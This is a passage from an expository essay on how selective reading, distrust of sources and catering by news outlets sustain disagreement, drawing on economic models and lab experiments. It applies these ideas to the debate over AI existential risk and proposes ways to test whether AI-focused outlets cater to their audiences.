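- A partisan source has an accuracy of only 0.3 but a correlation of 0.8 with her side's position. Its correlation with her reasoning is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.07, so she estimates its accuracy at 0.7.

She therefore trusts the partisan source more than the neutral one, although the partisan source is half as accurate. By the same calculation, she concludes that her side's position has a 0.5 correlation with the truth.

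In the model, people who see sources of every kind can disagree about as much as people who see only their own side's sources, and sometimes more. Disagreement is generally small if everybody sees the same unbiased source, but people who distrust the other side's sources learn little from reading them. These results matter for distinguishing selective exposure from rival explanations of disagreement.

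Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, describe another mistake, which they call pre-screening. People use an expert's report to judge how credible he is, then use that new judgment to decide how much weight to give the same report, so the report counts twice. When Clara's colleague contradicted her, her belief should have fallen to 0.41. If she had first lowered her estimate of the chance that he was good to 34% and then used that figure to weigh his report, her belief would have fallen only to 0.49.

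Pre-screening also makes the order of reports matter. Suppose two people start at 0.5 on a claim and hear from two experts who contradict each other. Each expert has an even chance of being good, so the two reports should cancel and leave both people at 0.5. But someone who pre-screens and hears "true" first goes to 0.85, decides that the second expert has only a 29% chance of being good, and ends at 0.60. Someone who pre-screens and hears "false" first ends at 0.40, despite having the same priors and information. Hsiaw and Cheng think that differing first impressions of credibility can create lasting disagreement, and they add that too little trust is hard to undo.

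### Well-informed colleagues and familiar ones

People also choose advisers for a reason unrelated to agreement. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) describes a model in which people face a new question each period, and the answer is a number nobody can see. Each person has some information about the answer and a perspective, which is the answer she would expect without any information. Her opinion is a weighted average of the two. Each person may then hear one other person's opinion. Everyone knows how good everyone else's information is, but not what their perspectives are.

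A listener therefore doesn't know how much of an opinion comes from information and how much from perspective. Write π for the quality of the speaker's information and *v* for how precisely the listener knows his perspective. The noise in his opinion, from her point of view, is

1/π + 1/(π²*v*)

Suppose poor information has a quality of 1, good information has a quality of 2, and *v* is 0.3 for a stranger. A well-informed stranger's opinion then has a noise of 1.33. The opinion of a poorly informed colleague whose perspective she knows exactly has a noise of only 1, so she prefers to listen to the colleague.

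Each time she hears a colleague's opinion, she learns more about his perspective, and in this example *v* rises by 0.25 to 0.75, depending on how well informed they both are. Once *v* passes 3, she prefers him to any stranger, even when he is as poorly informed as possible and the stranger is as well informed as possible. This takes 4 to 11 conversations, after which she never consults a stranger.

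The long-run outcome depends on how uncertain people initially are about each other's perspectives. Sethi and Yildiz's formulas give the following results for this example, where the answers have a standard deviation of 1.

| Initial uncertainty about a perspective (standard deviation) | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Everyone consults whoever is best informed |
| Between 1.4 and 3.8 | People usually settle on a few advisers |
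| Above 3.8 | Everyone keeps the first adviser they chose |

When the uncertainty is between 2 and 3.8, the population can also split by chance into groups whose members consult only each other. In simulations with 15 people and a value of 1.8, about 90% of people ended up with three, four or five advisers.

Two people who start with the same adviser can also end up listening to different ones. A well-informed listener can better guess what information the adviser had, so she learns more about his perspective and becomes more attached to him. Sethi and Yildiz apply this to journal editors and referees. With the same numbers, an editor who receives ten papers in a row from her own field will afterwards send papers from another field to the referee from her own. An editor from the other field would need eleven papers to become attached to the same referee.

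In this model, a listener cares how well she knows a colleague's perspective, not how close it is to her own, so a familiar opponent is as useful to her as a familiar ally. The model can therefore explain why research groups form closed circles, but the circles will be like-minded only if people begin by talking to those who agree with them.

### Relying on people who read for others

In the model of Hu and colleagues, people divide their attention between original sources and each other, and they listen most to those who read the original sources most. Suppose that news passes from a colleague to a listener twice as fast per unit of attention as it does from the original source. The model's formulas then imply that a colleague is worth listening to only if he gives the original source more than 0.69 units of attention. If he gives it 1 unit, each of the others gives him 0.27 units. If he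 gives it 1.5, they each give him 0.62, more than twice as much.

The others then read less, but his extra reading more than makes up for it, and everyone in the group is better informed. This works only if listeners know how much he reads and he passes on the news truthfully. It also makes more of the group depend on one person's luck. When preferences are mild and the group is small, everyone in the model may listen to the same source, including the people it leans against, so closed groups don't always form.

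Bowen and colleagues study listeners who know which of their friends pass on only one side's news, but misjudge how often those friends receive news at all. Suppose, for example, that a claim is false, each item of news is right 55% of the time, and everyone, including the listener, receives an item in 80% of periods. The listener has one friend, who passes on only the items that favor the claim. If she knows the 80% figure, she interprets his silences correctly and eventually learns that the claim is false. If she thinks he receives news in only 50% of periods, her odds that the claim is true typically grow by about 1.4% per period, until she is nearly certain of it.

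If the news were right 60% of the time, she would learn the truth despite her mistake, and it would take two such friends to mislead her. But better news can also increase polarization, by leading some people to the truth while others, with more one-sided friends, continue to go wrong. Bowen and colleagues suggest news aggregators as a remedy, because a summary of many items can be more reliable than any single one.

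### Why comparing conclusions does not undo the divergence

An obvious objection to all these models is that people who disagree usually know that they do, and another person's conclusion is itself evidence. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for a claim if their posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on. So one might expect people to resolve a disagreement just by comparing conclusions.

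Suppose two research groups have read each other's papers for years. One gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a proposed AI safety method will fail, and the other gives it 0.2. If both started at 0.5, the first group's evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 4 and the second's a ratio of one quarter. Each can work this out from the other's figure. If the evidence is independent, it cancels, and both groups return to 0.5 without sharing any data.

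The argument requires the groups to have the same prior, know what each other has read, and trust each other's competence. Any of these conditions may fail in real groups.

#### Differing priors

If the groups started at 0.7 and 0.3 and both know this, comparing their current probabilities returns them to 0.7 and 0.3, just as disclosing everything did for A and B. If they don't know each other's priors, the comparison has a smaller effect. For example, B may think A is as likely to have always been at 0.936 as to have reached it through her two reports. Her probability then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 for him, and he moves from 0.064 to 0.11 instead of returning to 0.3.

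Papers report results but seldom what their authors believed beforehand. Two groups that have followed each other for years can probably guess each other's priors well because, as Sethi and Yildiz argue, each has seen how the other responds to many results. Their priors will still differ, but that difference should not preserve much of the gap that selective reading added. It could preserve more on a new question, where neither group knows the other's starting point.

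People with different priors also expect different things from evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* notes that both expect a fully informative experiment to end their disagreement, but they differ on where the other will end up. They also differ on what weaker evidence will do. If two groups assign a claim probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and run a test that is right 80% of the time, the first group expects the second to rise to 0.43 on average, and the second expects the first to fall to 0.57. Each expects the other to move toward its own view, and if that doesn't happen, each may start to doubt the other's reasoning.

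#### Uncertainty about what the other has read

Suppose again that both groups started at 0.5. If the second group has not read the first group's results, its estimate of 0.2 reflects separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, and the first group should move from 0.8 to 0.5. But if the second group has read those results and still says 0.2, its other evidence must have a ratio of one sixteenth, and the first group should move to 0.2. A group that wrongly assumes its critics haven't read its work will move too little.

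This is the easiest condition to check for groups that publish, because their citations show roughly what they have read, though not how closely. Uncertainty remains about unpublished results, especially failed experiments, but each group can ask the other about them. If a gap persists for this reason, it should shrink quickly once they ask.

#### Doubt about competence

The groups may also discount each other's conclusions because they doubt each other's judgment. Clara's confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.41 when her colleague first contradicted her. If he had already contradicted her on five other claims, she would give him a 4% chance of being a good source, and a sixth contradiction would lower her confidence only to 0.62. If she thought an ordinary source was no better than a coin toss, she would give him a 1% chance of being good after five contradictions, and her confidence would stay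 at 0.80 whatever he said next.

Knowing each other's published views does not help the two groups agree, because each disagreement is a reason to trust the other group less. Aumann's theorem still applies when people doubt each other's reliability, provided they share priors about everything, including who is reliable and the questions they have used to judge each other. Clara and David started with the same view of their colleague. They came to trust him differently because they had different priors on the five earlier claims, and that difference in trust led them to disagree about a sixth claim, on which their priors were the same. Two groups can therefore start with the same probability for a new claim and still be unable to settle it by comparing conclusions.

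If selective reading has widened the gap between groups like these, comparing conclusions might not close it. Of the three possible reasons, the most plausible is that each group doubts the other's competence. The groups could test this by exchanging data that each can check without relying on the other's judgment, or by judging results without knowing which group produced them. If the gap then narrows, distrust was part of the cause.

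Settled questions also reduce distrust. If Clara and David learned that their colleague had been right on all five claims, they would both give him an 86% chance of being good, whatever they had thought beforehand. If he had been wrong even once, both would know that he was ordinary. Similarly, in a version of Sethi and Yildiz's model where the answer becomes public after each period and the listeners are separate from the experts, all the listeners come to listen to the same few experts, although these are not always the best informed. Groups that disagree about an event decades away can build trust in this way only by comparing records on questions that are settled sooner.

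## How sources adapt to what their audience believes

The sources that A, B and Clara consulted reported the same way to every audience. But newspapers and podcasts need an audience to survive, so they have a reason to adapt to it. A source caters when it shapes its reports to fit what its audience already believes. If sources cater, two camps can end up with different evidence even if neither sought out a source that leans its way.

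Economists have two main explanations for why sources cater to their audience's beliefs. One assumes that people dislike news that contradicts them. The other assumes that people want only the truth but, like Clara, judge a source partly by whether it agrees with them. They lead to different predictions about competition and about what happens once the truth comes out.

### Readers who dislike being contradicted

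Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) develop the first explanation in *The Market for News*. In their model, newspapers slant the news by choosing which details to report, without inventing any. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One paper runs a headline about growing fears of recession, reports that 200,000 more people are out of work and quotes a gloomy economist. Another runs a headline about a coming turnaround, reports a rise of "just 0.2 percent" and quotes a cheerful stock-market strategist. Both stories are accurate, but the first omits the old rate and the second omits the new one.

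In the model, a reader's satisfaction with a paper is

*u* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − price

Here *u* is what the news is worth to her, *s* is the slant, *n* is the report (the facts plus the slant) and *b* is what she already believes. The second term is there because seeing past slant takes effort, and the third because she dislikes reading things that conflict with her belief. If the weights χ and φ are equal, the report she likes best is halfway between the facts and her belief.

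Suppose the news is about an economic index, where 0 is average and higher is better, and this month's facts put it at 0.4. The table sets the weights to 1, *u* to 5.5 and the month-to-month variance of the facts to 1. Its last column gives the average squared distance between what readers read and the facts.

| Market | What the papers report | Price | Average squared slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper, all readers believe 1 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
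| Two papers, all readers believe 1 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One paper, beliefs spread from −1 to 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Two papers, beliefs spread from −1 to 1 | −0.55 and 0.95 | 3 | 0.81 |

When all readers share a belief, adding a second newspaper lowers the price but does not reduce slant. The two newspapers offer the same product, so they undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Neither gains by slanting less, because readers would like it less. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that coverage of a foreign country most readers distrust may work this way.

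When readers disagree, a single paper aims at the middle, but two papers move apart. Their reasoning resembles that of two shops on one street, which can each charge more if they are not next door to each other. Suppose the papers start by aiming at the most extreme readers, at −1 and 1. Each then has half the readers and charges 2. If the first paper aims at −1.2 instead, its share falls to about 48%, but it can charge 2.13, so it earns more. The papers keep moving until they aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond any reader they have. A paper's slant is therefore a poor guide to what its readers believe. (If readers are very far apart, the papers stay closer together, because otherwise people in the middle would stop buying.)

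For the same reason, Mullainathan and Shleifer doubted that more Western news channels would moderate opinion in the Arab world. People who already liked the Western view would watch them, and al-Jazeera might become more extreme to distinguish itself.

These readers buy a paper because it agrees with them, so their choice does not meet the second condition for rational selective exposure, that it should help them decide. Mullainathan and Shleifer also show that if readers wanted only information, papers would not slant their reports, whether there were one or two. Calvert and Suen reached a different conclusion because the advisers in their models could give only a recommendation. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a paper can report a number, and an accurate number is useful to readers whatever they believe.

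### Reading both papers

When opposing papers slant the news by leaving out facts, a reader can correct for the slant by reading both. Suppose a story consists of ten facts, six favorable to the government and four unfavorable. The friendly paper leaves out three of the unfavorable facts, and the hostile paper leaves out four of the favorable ones. Someone who reads both sees all ten facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that a divided public helps such a reader, even though it makes each paper more slanted.

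The remedy works only if the papers lean opposite ways. If both are friendly and one omits two unfavorable facts while the other omits three, the second may report nothing that the first left out. Where the whole public shares a belief, a careful reader may therefore be unable to find the missing facts in any paper. The remedy also works less well if the papers follow different rules for what to leave out, because some facts may then appear in neither.

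German coverage of Thomas Piketty's book on inequality, which became a worldwide success in 2014, is an example of omission. *Capital in the 21st Century and Bias in German Print Media* (Schinke 2015) compares the coverage in the main newspapers and magazines. The conservative *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reviewed the book neutrally in January, when few people had heard of it. After Piketty's American tour in April, it printed mostly criticism, and it published a long interview in which he answered his critics on its website but not in print. In the autumn, two conservative papers were still repeating a claim by the *Financial Times* that his data contained errors, without mentioning the replies. The left-wing *Frankfurter Rundschau* praised the book and barely mentioned the criticism. Someone who read papers from both sides would have learned about the data, the alleged errors and the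 replies.

Schinke, who had written his master's thesis under Piketty, calls the evidence anecdotal. It does not show whether the papers were following their readers or their own journalists' opinions. The *Financial Times* is also an exception to the pattern, since it later named the book its business book of the year.

### Readers who want the truth but cannot check it

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed the second explanation in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers in their model get no pleasure from agreement, but they judge outlets as Clara judged her colleague. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to withhold accurate but surprising findings.

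In a simplified version, suppose readers give H a probability of 0.7, as A does, and think an outlet is equally likely to be good or ordinary. A good outlet always finds and reports the truth, while an ordinary outlet's investigations are right 80% of the time. Now suppose an ordinary outlet, which also started at 0.7, finds evidence against H.

1. Its evidence lowers the probability of H to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37%. It now has good reason to think H false.
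2. A good outlet would report H 70% of the time and an honest ordinary one 62% of the time. Reporting H therefore raises the chance that readers think it is good from 50% to 53%, and reporting against H lowers it to 44%.
3. If the truth never comes out, the outlet does better to report H.
4. If the truth comes out before readers judge, they raise the chance to 56% if the outlet was right and lower it to zero if it was wrong. An honest report would be right 63% of the time, and a report of H only 37%.

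Ordinary outlets do better by reporting honestly if the truth comes out at least 38% of the time. If the truth comes out 20% of the time, they suppress about 11% of their findings against H, and if it never comes out, they suppress 21%. They stop at 21% because they then report H 70% of the time, as often as a good outlet does, and agreeing with their audience no longer improves their reputation.

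This hurts readers even though they understand what the outlets are doing. When H is false, ordinary outlets report that it is false only 63% of the time, down from 80%. An outlet whose readers put the probability of H at 0.3, like B, suppresses findings in favor of H in the same proportion. Two equally skilled outlets with the same evidence can therefore publish opposite reports.

In this model, competition can reduce slant because an independent rival may expose a false report, just as later events could. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model a rival never has this effect, because readers who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed do not punish a paper for doing so. The two explanations therefore differ most in what they predict about questions that are soon settled. For example, an outlet that wants to seem accurate should report the likely winner of next week's election honestly, while an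 outlet whose readers want their beliefs confirmed has less reason to.

The question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 is at the other extreme. An outlet that gives a high or low probability now will not learn for decades who was right, and if it correctly predicted human extinction, nobody would be left to give it credit. Outlets covering this question therefore have the strongest reason to agree with their readers, even if those readers want only the truth. An outlet's record on nearer questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, could improve its reporting on this one, but only if its audience keeps track of that record.

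### How catering affects two camps

Most members of A's and B's camps learned the truth because a like-minded source would publish proof against its readers' view when it had any. Catering to readers makes that less likely. If outlets suppress a third of such proof, one reading exposes a wrong view 40% of the time instead of 60%.

If B knows this, he reads three sources before stopping instead of two, with the cost per reading still at 0.1. If H is true, 21.6% of his camp never find out, compared with 16% before. If he still believes the figure is 60%, he stops after two sources and 36% of his camp never find out, though each of them thinks he has only a 6.4% chance of being wrong. So catering does more damage when readers don't know about it.

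### American newspapers in 2005

To test whether newspapers cater to their readers, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the papers' slant by comparing their language with that of politicians. They searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases of two or three words that one party used much more often than the other. For example, Republicans called the tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then counted the articles that contained each phrase in 433 daily newspapers, which had 74% of the country's daily circulation. They excluded Associated Press stories and, where they could, opinion pieces.

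A newspaper's score shows whether its language resembles that of a Republican or a Democrat in Congress. The score only compares newspapers with each other, so it cannot show that any of them is inaccurate. It can also be misleading. The *Chicago Defender* scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often used the phrase "African American," so Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped it.

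They first tested whether readers prefer newspapers that share their politics. They had circulation figures by postal area for 290 of the newspapers, and estimated each area's politics from its residents' political donations. Within a city, newspapers with a Republican slant sold relatively better in more Republican areas, and those with a Democratic slant in more Democratic areas. Because the comparison is within one market, it doesn't depend on conservative cities having conservative newspapers.

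They then calculated the slant that would earn each paper the most money, assuming it was the only paper in its area. On average, papers' actual slant was close to this. The politics of potential readers accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant between papers. The owner's identity accounted for about 4%, which was not statistically significant, and owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

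There is good evidence that newspapers follow their readers' politics to some extent. To check whether newspapers were shaping those politics instead, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the share of people in each area who went to church at least monthly, which predicts voting but which newspapers are unlikely to change. The relationship between readers' politics and slant remained. Readers' politics leave about four-fifths of the variation in slant unexplained, though part of that is probably error in measuring slant.

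The study cannot show why readers prefer like-minded papers. They may enjoy agreement, take it as a sign of quality, or want a paper that makes the same judgments they would. The study also does little to test whether competing papers move apart, because it treats each newspaper as a local monopoly.

### Audience capture online

An online outlet can see within hours how people respond to each item, while a newspaper learns what its readers like more slowly, from its sales. This quick response may lead to a feedback loop that researchers call audience capture, in which an outlet notices that one part of its audience responds most strongly, publishes more of what that part likes, and so attracts more people like them.

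Malkamäki and Gronow (2026), in *Audience Capture, Selective Exposure, Affective Assimilation or Ideological Sorting?*, looked for signs of this in Finland, where climate politics has become polarized even though mainstream outlets do not line up with political parties. They studied 107,005 Twitter posts from 2015 to 2023 in which 10,646 users linked to climate news from 77 outlets. They sorted the users by whom they retweeted into a conservative-right, a moderate-right and a liberal-left bloc.

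The blocs increasingly linked to different outlets, and conservative users linked to more tabloid articles. Malkamäki and Gronow consider this consistent with audience capture. The blocs also chose increasingly different articles from the same outlets, though to a lesser degree. Their tone when commenting on the same articles diverged only slightly.

Their data cover what users shared, not what outlets published. The result would have been the same if conservative users had moved to tabloids whose climate coverage never changed, which would be selective exposure rather than audience capture. Showing audience capture would require measuring whether the tabloids' coverage changed after their audience did. People who post news links are also a small, politically active part of any outlet's readership, although audience capture may depend on these people.

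### Writing and talk about AI

Newsletters and podcasts about AI risk have the incentives these models describe. Their subject won't be settled for a long time, their audiences can easily leave, and some are aimed mainly at one camp. But incentives alone don't show that they cater to their audiences. A writer who has always been worried about AI will attract worried readers without changing what she writes, and her newsletter will match its audience as closely as if she had adapted to it.

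The *Lex Fridman Podcast* has run long interviews with guests from both camps. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the guests' arguments about AI risk. The models listed the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones, and sorted them into present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

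The guests reached 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and asked whether one person could hold both.

| Topic | Optimistic conclusions | Pessimistic conclusions | Pairs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 82.0% |
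| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 25.7% |

An optimist and a pessimist could usually both be right about jobs and relationships, but seldom about existential risk, so on that topic the two sides do disagree about the same thing. These figures are counts of conclusions, so a guest who talked at length about AI risk adds more to them than one who mentioned it once.

Koçak and colleagues find that the two sides rarely disagree about present facts. On existential risk and jobs, they disagree mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. On relationships, they disagree more about values and definitions. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who thinks advanced AI cannot be made permanently safe, agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects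 countermeasures to appear as AI improves, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that a catastrophe would leave no second chance, and that keeping a self-modifying system safe forever would require complex software that never has a bug.

This is some evidence against the idea that the camps disagree because their sources leave out different facts. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that people can keep disagreeing about causes however many facts they share. But a speaker's causal beliefs may come from years of reading one side's work. Koçak and colleagues analyze only what guests said, and make no claim about why. They also studied the podcast's guests, who have often heard the opposing arguments many times, rather than its listeners, who may not have.

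A podcast with guests from both camps resembles a pair of rival papers, because each guest argues one side at length. The single newspaper in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model instead prints one moderate report for everybody. Someone who plays every episode is like the reader who buys both papers, but someone who plays only the episodes with guests she likes is in effect choosing between two slanted outlets, as the Finnish users did when they picked different articles from the same newspaper.

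#### How to test whether AI outlets cater

Researchers could apply the method Gentzkow and Shapiro used on newspapers to outlets that cover AI. To build the index, they would need phrases that the concerned and skeptical camps use at very different rates, which they could take from each camp's published statements. They would also need to measure what each outlet's audience believes, for instance by asking its subscribers every year how likely they think an existential catastrophe is. If outlets cater to their audiences, a change in the audience's answers should come before a change in the outlet's language. If outlets persuade their audiences, or just attract people who agree, the audience's answers should not change first.

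A better test would use events that change an outlet's audience but not its author's opinions, such as a recommendation from a much larger newsletter that sends it thousands of readers from the other camp. If the outlet's slant then moves toward the newcomers' views, the author is probably catering to them. Researchers would also have to record who funds the outlet, because a sponsor or a paid campaign could change its content at the same time as its audience grew.

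To find out why an outlet caters to its readers, researchers could compare its claims about the next year with its claims about the next fifty years. Outlets that want to seem accurate should slant the short-term claims less, because readers will soon be able to check them. Outlets that give their readers the comfort of agreement should slant both.

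## Whether people choose sources as the models say

Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper data could not show whether people buy like-minded papers because they have correctly worked out that these are more useful to them, because they follow a mistaken rule of thumb, or just because they enjoy agreement. Experiments can separate these explanations better, because an experimenter can give each participant a prior, tell her exactly how each source behaves and pay her for correct answers.

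### False reports and missing reports

Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 344 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each round, a computer showed them an urn of 20 balls, of which 4 to 16 were green and the rest orange, and drew one. Each person chose one of two computerized advisers, knowing the exact probability of every report each adviser could give, and then guessed the ball's color. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid $10 if the guess in that round was right. Nobody learned the results of earlier rounds during the experiment.

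Someone who sees 14 green balls has a prior of 0.7 on green, like Reader A's prior on H. In six of the rounds, the advisers sometimes reported the wrong color. The green-leaning adviser always reported a green ball as green, but it reported an orange ball as orange only 70% of the time and as green otherwise. The orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. This is the same choice A faced, but with 70% instead of 60%, so a person who thinks green is likely should choose the green-leaning adviser.

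In six other rounds, the advisers never reported a wrong color but sometimes reported nothing. The green-leaning adviser revealed 70% of green balls and 30% of orange ones, and the orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. The same person should now choose the orange-leaning adviser, because it will tell her about most of the orange balls. If it reports nothing, she can guess green, as she would have without advice.

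The table gives the chance of a correct guess for someone who uses the reports as well as possible. An adviser is like-minded here if it leans toward the color that the person thinks is more likely.

| Prior and type of round | Like-minded adviser | Opposing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, false reports possible | 91% | 79% |
| 70%, missing reports possible | 79% | 91% |
| 80%, false reports possible | 94% | 80% |
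| 80%, missing reports possible | 86% | 94% |

In both types of round, the better adviser is the one more likely to prove her wrong. When false reports are possible, only the like-minded adviser can do that, because the opposing adviser also reports orange for some green balls. When reports can be missing, both can, but the opposing adviser does so more than twice as often. Che and Mierendorff would call that opposing adviser like-minded, since its silence makes green more likely. So whether a source counts as like-minded can depend on whether it is judged by its reports or by what its silence implies.

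People chose the better adviser 64% of the time when false reports were possible and 52% of the time when reports could be missing, which is hardly better than chance. Confusion about the task does not fully explain this, because they chose correctly 89% of the time in two control rounds, where one adviser was a more accurate version of the other.

Charness and colleagues then looked for a rule behind each person's 12 choices. About 70% of people fitted one of four rules with at most two exceptions, compared with 8% of simulated people who chose at random.

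| Rule | Choice if false reports are possible | Choice if reports can be missing | Share of people who fitted a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better adviser | Like-minded | Opposing | 35% |
| Seek confirmation | Like-minded | Like-minded | 35% |
| Seek contradiction | Opposing | Opposing | 17% |
| Seek certainty | Opposing | Like-minded | 13% |

About a quarter of people chose the better adviser under the models, and another quarter sought confirmation whether or not it was the better choice. Among the 31% whose choices fitted a rule without exception, 47% sought confirmation and 28% chose the better adviser. Certainty seekers, who wanted the adviser most likely to settle the question, chose the worse one every time. With a prior of 0.7, that adviser mostly settles the question by proving what they already thought, which doesn't change their guess.

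Two usual explanations for seeking confirmation cannot apply here. People had no reason to be attached to green or orange, especially as the likelier color kept changing. They also knew the advisers' exact accuracy, so, unlike Clara, they didn't need to judge an adviser by whether it agreed with them. Many chose deliberately, and about 70% could describe a clear strategy when the experimenters asked them to advise a future participant. Confirmation seekers often argued that the best adviser is the one most accurate about the likelier color. They overlooked that a person who guesses the likelier color is already right about it without help. Contradiction seekers wanted accuracy about the unlikely color, but overlooked that an adviser that reports that color too freely will often mislead them.

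People who reasoned well in other tasks were better at choosing an adviser. The experimenters also gave everyone Wason's card puzzle. Among those who solved it, 51% followed the best rule and 12% sought confirmation, compared with 21% and 27% of the others. Overconfidence does not seem to have caused the mistakes, since people who thought they had done well on the reasoning tests were more likely to choose the better adviser, even after allowing for their scores.

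### The pull of the more reliable source

The advisers in that experiment were equally accurate, but real sources often differ in reliability as well as in lean. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) varied both with 201 Americans recruited online. A jar held ten balls, of which either six or eight were blue, and people had to guess the color of one drawn at random. They could first consult a blue expert or a red expert. Some experts of each kind knew the ball's color and reported it truthfully, and the rest always reported their own color. A report of the color opposite to the expert's own was therefore always true. People played five rounds, learned the result after each, and earned $1 if their guess in one randomly chosen round was right.

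Blue was always the more likely color, so the blue expert was the like-minded one. The first three columns of the table describe the four versions of the experiment, each played by a different group. The next two columns give the chance of a correct guess for someone who uses the reports perfectly.

| Blue balls | Blue experts who know the color | Red experts who know the color | Accuracy with blue expert | Accuracy with red expert | Choices of the blue expert |
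|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| 8 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% | 70% | 72% | 82% | 24% |
| 8 of 10 | 30% | 70% | 86% | 80% | 24% |

When the experts were equally reliable, most people chose the like-minded one, which is the better choice by Calvert's argument. When the red experts were better informed, about three-quarters of people chose them. The red expert was then the better choice only if fewer than seven of the ten balls were blue. With eight blue balls, people should have chosen the blue expert, but they chose the red one as often as they did with six.

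Montanari and Nunnari attribute this mainly to base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to how likely something was before any evidence came in) and to a rule of thumb to listen to whoever is most reliable. They also consider that people may have wanted proof for its own sake. In the last version, the red expert gave proof 56% of the time and the blue expert 6%. But when the experts were equally reliable and eight balls were blue, the red expert still gave proof more often (40% against 10%), and 70% of choices went to the blue expert. A wish for proof cannot explain both results.

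The stakes were tiny, as someone who chose the red expert in every round of the last version lost about 6 cents on average. But mistakes were still common in the experiment by Charness and colleagues, where always choosing the worse adviser cost around a dollar.

Base-rate neglect weakens the pattern the models predict. In the models, people with stronger priors are harder to draw toward the other side's sources, but this experiment found no such effect. The experiment also suggests that an opposing source can attract people by being clearly more reliable, even when a like-minded one would serve them slightly better. That requires people to agree that it is more reliable. The experimenters told participants which source was more reliable, but two camps that judge a source by whether it agrees with them will often disagree about that.

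### What people do with the reports they get

A reader who ignores a like-minded source's rare contrary reports gains nothing from it. In Montanari and Nunnari's experiment, people acted on a blue expert's report of red 83% of the time, although that report proved the ball was red. When eight balls were blue and the experts were equally reliable, people gave the ball, on average, a 16% chance of being blue after such a report. With six blue balls, ignoring one such report in six would reduce the benefit of a blue expert from 20 points of accuracy to about 17.

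They made the opposite mistake with reports that followed an expert's lean. In the version with eight blue balls and better-informed red experts, a red expert's report of red should have left them 55% sure of blue, so they should still have guessed blue. On average, they were only 36% sure. Overall, people did slightly worse in this version than if they had consulted nobody and guessed blue every time, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Montanari and Nunnari did not pay people for stating their beliefs accurately, but they did pay for the guesses, which show the same pattern.

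To measure updating more carefully, Charness and colleagues assigned all four advisers in turn to 158 of their participants. People who had sought confirmation had chosen the wrong advisers, and they also formed the least accurate beliefs of any group. Resistance to contrary news does not explain this inaccuracy, because every group gave more weight to reports against the prior than to reports in its favor. Everyone also tended to change their beliefs too little.

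Their beliefs also had little to do with their choices. In rounds with missing reports, 35% of confirmation seekers' stated beliefs implied that the opposing adviser would help them more, but they almost never chose it. When the experimenters assigned them the better adviser, they used its advice fairly well. Confirmation seekers got 41% of the possible improvement in accuracy from the advisers they chose, and would have got 77% with the better adviser in every round. For certainty seekers, the figure would have risen from 21% to 94%.

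#### Allowing for what a one-sided sample leaves out

A reader of one-sided news also has to allow for the facts it omits. Calford and Chakraborty (2022), in *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, tested how well students at Purdue University do this. A computer drew seven random numbers from 1 to 100 and showed each student three of them, and the student estimated the average of all seven. Students could win either $14 or $3.50, and each point of error reduced the chance of winning the $14 by six percentage points.

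Sometimes all three visible numbers were 50 or below. The draws were independent, so the other four still had an expected value of 50.5 each. If the three averaged 25.5, the best estimate of the average of all seven was 39.8. Someone who took the sample at face value would answer 25.5, while someone who committed the gambler's fallacy, thinking that high numbers were now due, would answer above 39.8.

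Of the 54 students who saw one-sided samples at least three times, 34 (63%) showed no consistent bias, nine erred only toward the sample, and 11 erred only away from it. This standard is loose, because a student who erred toward the sample four times and away from it once would count as unbiased. If a student instead counts as biased when 80% of her estimates err in the same direction, 40 of the 54 were unbiased. One-sided samples did make estimates less accurate. Among students new to the task, the average distance from the best estimate was 4.9 points with mixed samples and about 7 with one-sided ones.

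These results support the models' assumption that a reader who understands a source's lean can correct for it. But the omission here was as easy to understand as possible. Nobody had to judge how much was left out, whereas the listeners in Bowen and colleagues' model go wrong because they misjudge how much their friends leave out.

Another 30 students chose their own samples. Each saw one number and could then ask for two more, both from the same half of the range, both from the other half, or one from each. They also learned which half each unseen number came from. At equal prices, about 90% of choices produced a mixture of high and low numbers. When a mixture meant giving up between $1 and $1.40, about 20% of choices still produced one. Students who were worse at estimating were more likely to want a mixture, perhaps because it made their task easier.

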